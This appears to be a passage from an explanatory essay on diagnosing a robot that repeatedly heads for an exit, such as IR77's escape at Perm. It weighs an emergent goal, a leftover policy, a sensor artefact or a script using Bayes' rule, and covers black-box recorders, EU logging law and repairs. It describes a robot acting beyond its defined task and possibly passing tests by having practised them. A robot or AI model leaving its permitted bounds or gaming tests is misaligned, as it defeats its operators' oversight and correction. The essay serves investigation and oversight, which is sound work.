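Suppose the robot chooses the exit over its dock in 80% of runs, and the dock over a broom cupboard in 80%. The scores in each of these pairs differ by ln 4, so the exit and the cupboard differ by 2 ln 4, and the robot should choose the exit over the cupboard in about 94% of runs. If it does so in only half, fixed scores can't describe its choices, and the engineers should look for something else that varied, such as the layout of the room. Consistent choices don't prove that the robot has a goal, because a light-seeking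 robot would also rank places consistently, by their brightness.

### How far two results can shift the odds

Few of these results settle the matter alone. Engineers can combine them with *Bayes' rule*, which gives the probability of each reading after a result:

P(reading | result) = P(result | reading) · P(reading) / Σ [ P(result | r) · P(r) ]

The sum runs over all four readings r. The *likelihood*, P(result | reading), is the chance of getting that result if the reading is true. The likelihoods below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them on real robots.

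The engineers start by giving each reading a 25% probability. They reprogram the robot, and it returns to the exit. This result is 90% likely under every reading, so each stays at 25%. Kivokurtsev's remark about IR77 reports the same kind of result, so even if it is true, it doesn't favour any of the four.

Next the engineers lock the old door and open a new one, and the robot drives to the old place. This result is 90% likely if the robot is following a script, and the remaining 10% covers an operator who steers it to the new door. It is 60% likely under a leftover policy, because some learned responses depend on one particular place and others on doorways in general. It is 30% likely if the behavior is an artefact, since light and open space move with the door but the effect of a worn wheel does not. It is 10% likely if the robot has a goal, because the robot might fail to detect the new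 door.

The engineers then put a barrier across the robot's route, with a clear way round it, and the robot pushes at the barrier. If the robot has a goal, the chance of it doing this is only 5%. If it is following a script, the chance is 70%, which isn't higher because some route planners go round obstacles.

| | Goal | Leftover | Artefact | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the robot returns | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
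| Likelihood of going to the old place | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood of pushing at the barrier | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Product of the two likelihoods | 0.005 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| **Probability after both results** | 0.4% | 31% | 13% | 55% |
| Product of likelihoods for the opposite results | 0.855 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| **Probability after the opposite results** | 61% | 11% | 25% | 2% |

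The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out. The four products add up to 1.145, so the probability of a script is 0.63 / 1.145, or about 55%. A goal is almost ruled out, but a leftover policy is still a serious possibility at 31%.

If the robot instead finds the new door and takes the detour, each likelihood is 1 minus the earlier figure, so for a goal the product is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The probability of a goal rises to 61%, but the probability of an artefact stays at 25%. This is because daylight comes through the new door, so a robot that drives towards light will find it as readily as one that is trying to leave. The light-seeking robot may also get round the barrier if light comes past the side.

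The next test is therefore to cover the light. Suppose the probability that the robot still goes to the exit in the dark is 0.9 under the goal reading, 0.6 under a leftover policy, 0.3 under an artefact and 0.9 under a script. If it goes, the probability of a goal rises to about 77% and that of an artefact falls to 11%. If it stays, an artefact becomes the most likely reading at about 62%, and the probability of a goal falls to 22%.

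Test results can also conflict. If a robot finds the new door but then pushes at the barrier, the probability of the artefact reading is about 50%, compared with 34% for a leftover policy and only 6% for a goal.

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, once an engineer knows which reading is true, the first result gives no further clue about the second. This is often false, because each reading covers several mechanisms. Suppose that under the script reading, the robot follows a stored route in nine cases out of ten and a hidden operator steers it in the tenth, and that the operator always finds the new door and takes the detour. The likelihood of both results together is then at least 0.1, not 0.03, and the script reading's final probability is about 7% instead of 2%.

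The same mistake can make an engineer too certain after repeated runs. If the robot drives to the old place ten times from the same mark, the engineer might multiply by 0.9 / 0.6 ten times and conclude that a script is about 58 times as likely as a leftover policy. But a robot whose learned responses depend on that place would probably go there all ten times too, so ten runs of one test give much less evidence than a few different tests.

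The starting probabilities also matter. An engineer who knows that a robot contains no learned network should assign almost no probability to a leftover policy or an emergent goal. Even with a learned network, unintended goals may be rare. If a goal starts at 1% and the other three readings at 33% each, seeing the robot find the new door and take the detour raises the probability of a goal to only about 5%, and an artefact becomes the most probable explanation at 62%.

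### When a test gives the wrong answer

A robot that has learned in varied rooms to approach any doorway can pass most of these tests out of habit. To detect the habit, the engineers need a room where the only doorway the robot can see leads to a cupboard. The way out must be behind the robot and already on its map. A robot with the goal of leaving should turn round.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a robot has no goal when it has one but plans badly. Such a robot may push at a barrier because it can't work out the detour. The engineers can check this by telling the robot to go to an ordinary destination behind an identical barrier. If it gets round the barrier only half the time, then even a robot with a goal would have at least a 50% chance of pushing at the barrier on the way to the exit, rather than the 5% assumed in the worked example. Changing only that figure raises the probability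 of a goal in the first case from 0.4% to about 4%.

If a robot learns during testing, the tests change it. It may push at the barrier on Monday and go round it by Wednesday, after a few dozen failures have led to changes in its weights. Wednesday's result then shows what the robot can learn, but is weak evidence of why it went to the exit the week before. The engineers should save a complete copy of the robot's software and data before the first run and restore it before each later one. Restoring only the weights is not enough, since the robot may have marked the barrier on its map. Psychologists took a similar precaution with their rats, withholding the food during tests so that the rats could not learn from it.

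Restoring the copy keeps the robot from carrying anything over from one run to the next, so it can't discover that the door no longer leads outside. A second series of runs, with learning switched on, would show whether the robot stops going to the door once it has had the chance to find out.

Bayes' rule divides probability only among the explanations on the list, but a robot may have a worn wheel and a leftover policy at once, or a fault that nobody has thought of. When results contradict each other, the engineers should suspect a combination before adjusting the likelihoods to make one reading fit.

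### What an investigator needs on record

Many of these tests require the robot as it was when it misbehaved, but its makers may have overwritten the software before anyone investigates. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, argue that accidents with robots that work among people should be investigated as rigorously as air and rail accidents. They imagine an elderly woman who collapses at home while her care robot wanders about instead of calling for help. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong. Anyone who wanted to know about IR77 depended on its makers in much the same way.

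Their framework uses three questions from established accident investigation: what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again. It also separates learning from blame. In aviation, investigators may use what they collect after a major accident only to improve safety, not to punish anyone. Under such a rule, an engineer is more likely to admit leaving a gate open. Investigators also look beyond the machine, because accidents usually happen when several weak safeguards fail together. If the company's account of Perm is accurate, the findings should include the open gate and the 40 minutes in which nobody noticed the robot was gone, whatever sent it towards the gate.

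Investigators need a recorder to find out what happened. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. The recorder stores time-stamped sensor readings, the movements the software commanded, those the motors made, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect what the robot does.

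Several of the draft's fields would help explain why a robot was at an exit. The demanded and actual motor values show whether it pushed against a barrier, because the wheels would not make the movement the software commanded. If the accelerometer registers travel while the wheels have no command, somebody was probably carrying the robot. Camera images show whether the door was open. The field for text commands can show an instruction to leave, though recording commands from a handheld controller might require one of the extra fields that manufacturers can define.

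The draft requires operational records to contain only size, date, time and a code for detecting corrupted data. Every field for sensors, movements and decisions is optional, so a recorder could comply and still be useless for this purpose. An optional version field identifies the robot's version or model, but no field is reserved for its software version. An investigator who wants to compare the robot before and after reprogramming would need the manufacturer to have added one.

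When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest record. If it holds 36,000 records and writes ten a second, it keeps only the last hour. If staff bring a stray robot back and leave it running over lunch, it could overwrite the whole record of the escape.

The field for reasons suits a handwritten program better than a neural network, which contains no written reason for turning right. For a network, a saved copy of the weights is more useful, because engineers can run it on the recorded camera images and check whether it outputs the same turn. They can then alter one feature of an image, such as the green exit sign, and see whether the turn disappears.

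Recorded data also help investigators judge what people tell them. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with volunteers, one of whom wore a powered upper-body frame. Other volunteers acted as investigators, interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, and considered their accounts together with the black box data. Comparing accounts with data in this way could show whether a robot that witnesses said went to the exit "persistently" did so in nine runs out of ten or in three out of fifty.

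Some of this record-keeping becomes a legal duty in the European Union on 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, starts to apply. It requires machinery to collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any modification of the software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not. Machinery must also identify the installed software it needs to operate safely. Manufacturers must enable a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale or into use, and the log must cover five years after each upload.

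Stricter rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space, which would cover a robot that leaves the building. People must be able to correct them at all times to maintain the machines' safety. For software-based safety systems, the machine must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure the data remain available for a year.

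These rules would still leave an investigator short of evidence. The five-year log and the decision data are only for demonstrating conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so these provisions give a journalist or an injured passer-by no right to see them. Evidence that somebody changed a file also doesn't preserve the old version. The decision data cover safety systems, and a network that chooses where to drive might not count as one. The regulation also exempts machinery specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories, which might include some prototypes.

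In July 2026 the European Union amended the regulation through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment left the start date and these logging rules unchanged, but machinery will no longer fall directly under the EU AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that manufacturers should in principle not need a second conformity assessment, but that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

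Critics object to the wait. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the hypothetical case of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person. The driver has no record that could show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. If the brake counts as self-evolving, the duty to keep safety-decision data from January 2027 partly answers this objection, because a record should then exist. But the driver would have to persuade an authority to request it, and it might show only that the brake failed to detect anyone, not why.

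Until the law requires more, a company that wants to diagnose its robots should keep complete copies of the software, settings, maps and weights from before and after every change. It should also keep the training data and the scoring program, because without them nobody can check whether training ever favoured the exit.

### The repair for each cause

When two readings remain plausible, it makes sense to try the quicker repair first. In the worked example, the script reading had a probability of 55% and the leftover-policy reading 31%. Correcting a waypoint takes minutes and retraining may take weeks, so the engineers should correct the waypoint, repeat the same tests and retrain only if the robot still goes to the exit.

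If the robot was following a stored route, the engineers have to correct the destination everywhere the robot might load it from, including the start-up file and the backups. They should then switch the robot off and on again before testing it, in case the change lasted only for the session. If somebody was steering the robot, the engineers need to find out who had access, cancel the old passwords and access tokens, and record every command from then on.

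A sensor artefact calls for a repair to the robot or the room. The engineers can replace a worn wheel, recalibrate a compass or put film on a glass door so that the laser scanner detects it. They can also mark the area beyond the exit as forbidden on the map, but this helps only if the robot locates itself accurately. Retraining is the wrong remedy because a network can learn to steer left to compensate for a wheel that pulls right, and it will then steer wrongly once someone replaces the wheel.

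If the robot is following a leftover policy, the engineers should retrain it along the whole approach to the exit, with the exit in view, both in the workshop and in the building where it works. If they replace the network instead, they should first remove recordings of trips to the exit from the training data. Either way, they need to check afterwards that the robot can still do its job.

If the robot has an emergent goal, the engineers have to change its training. They have to add situations in which the intended and unintended goals lead to different actions, like the rooms with an unmapped alcove for the exploring robot, and score those situations correctly. They should reserve some kinds of room for testing, or the robot may pass because it has practised the test. Until the retrained robot passes, they should lock every exit, including those it has never used.
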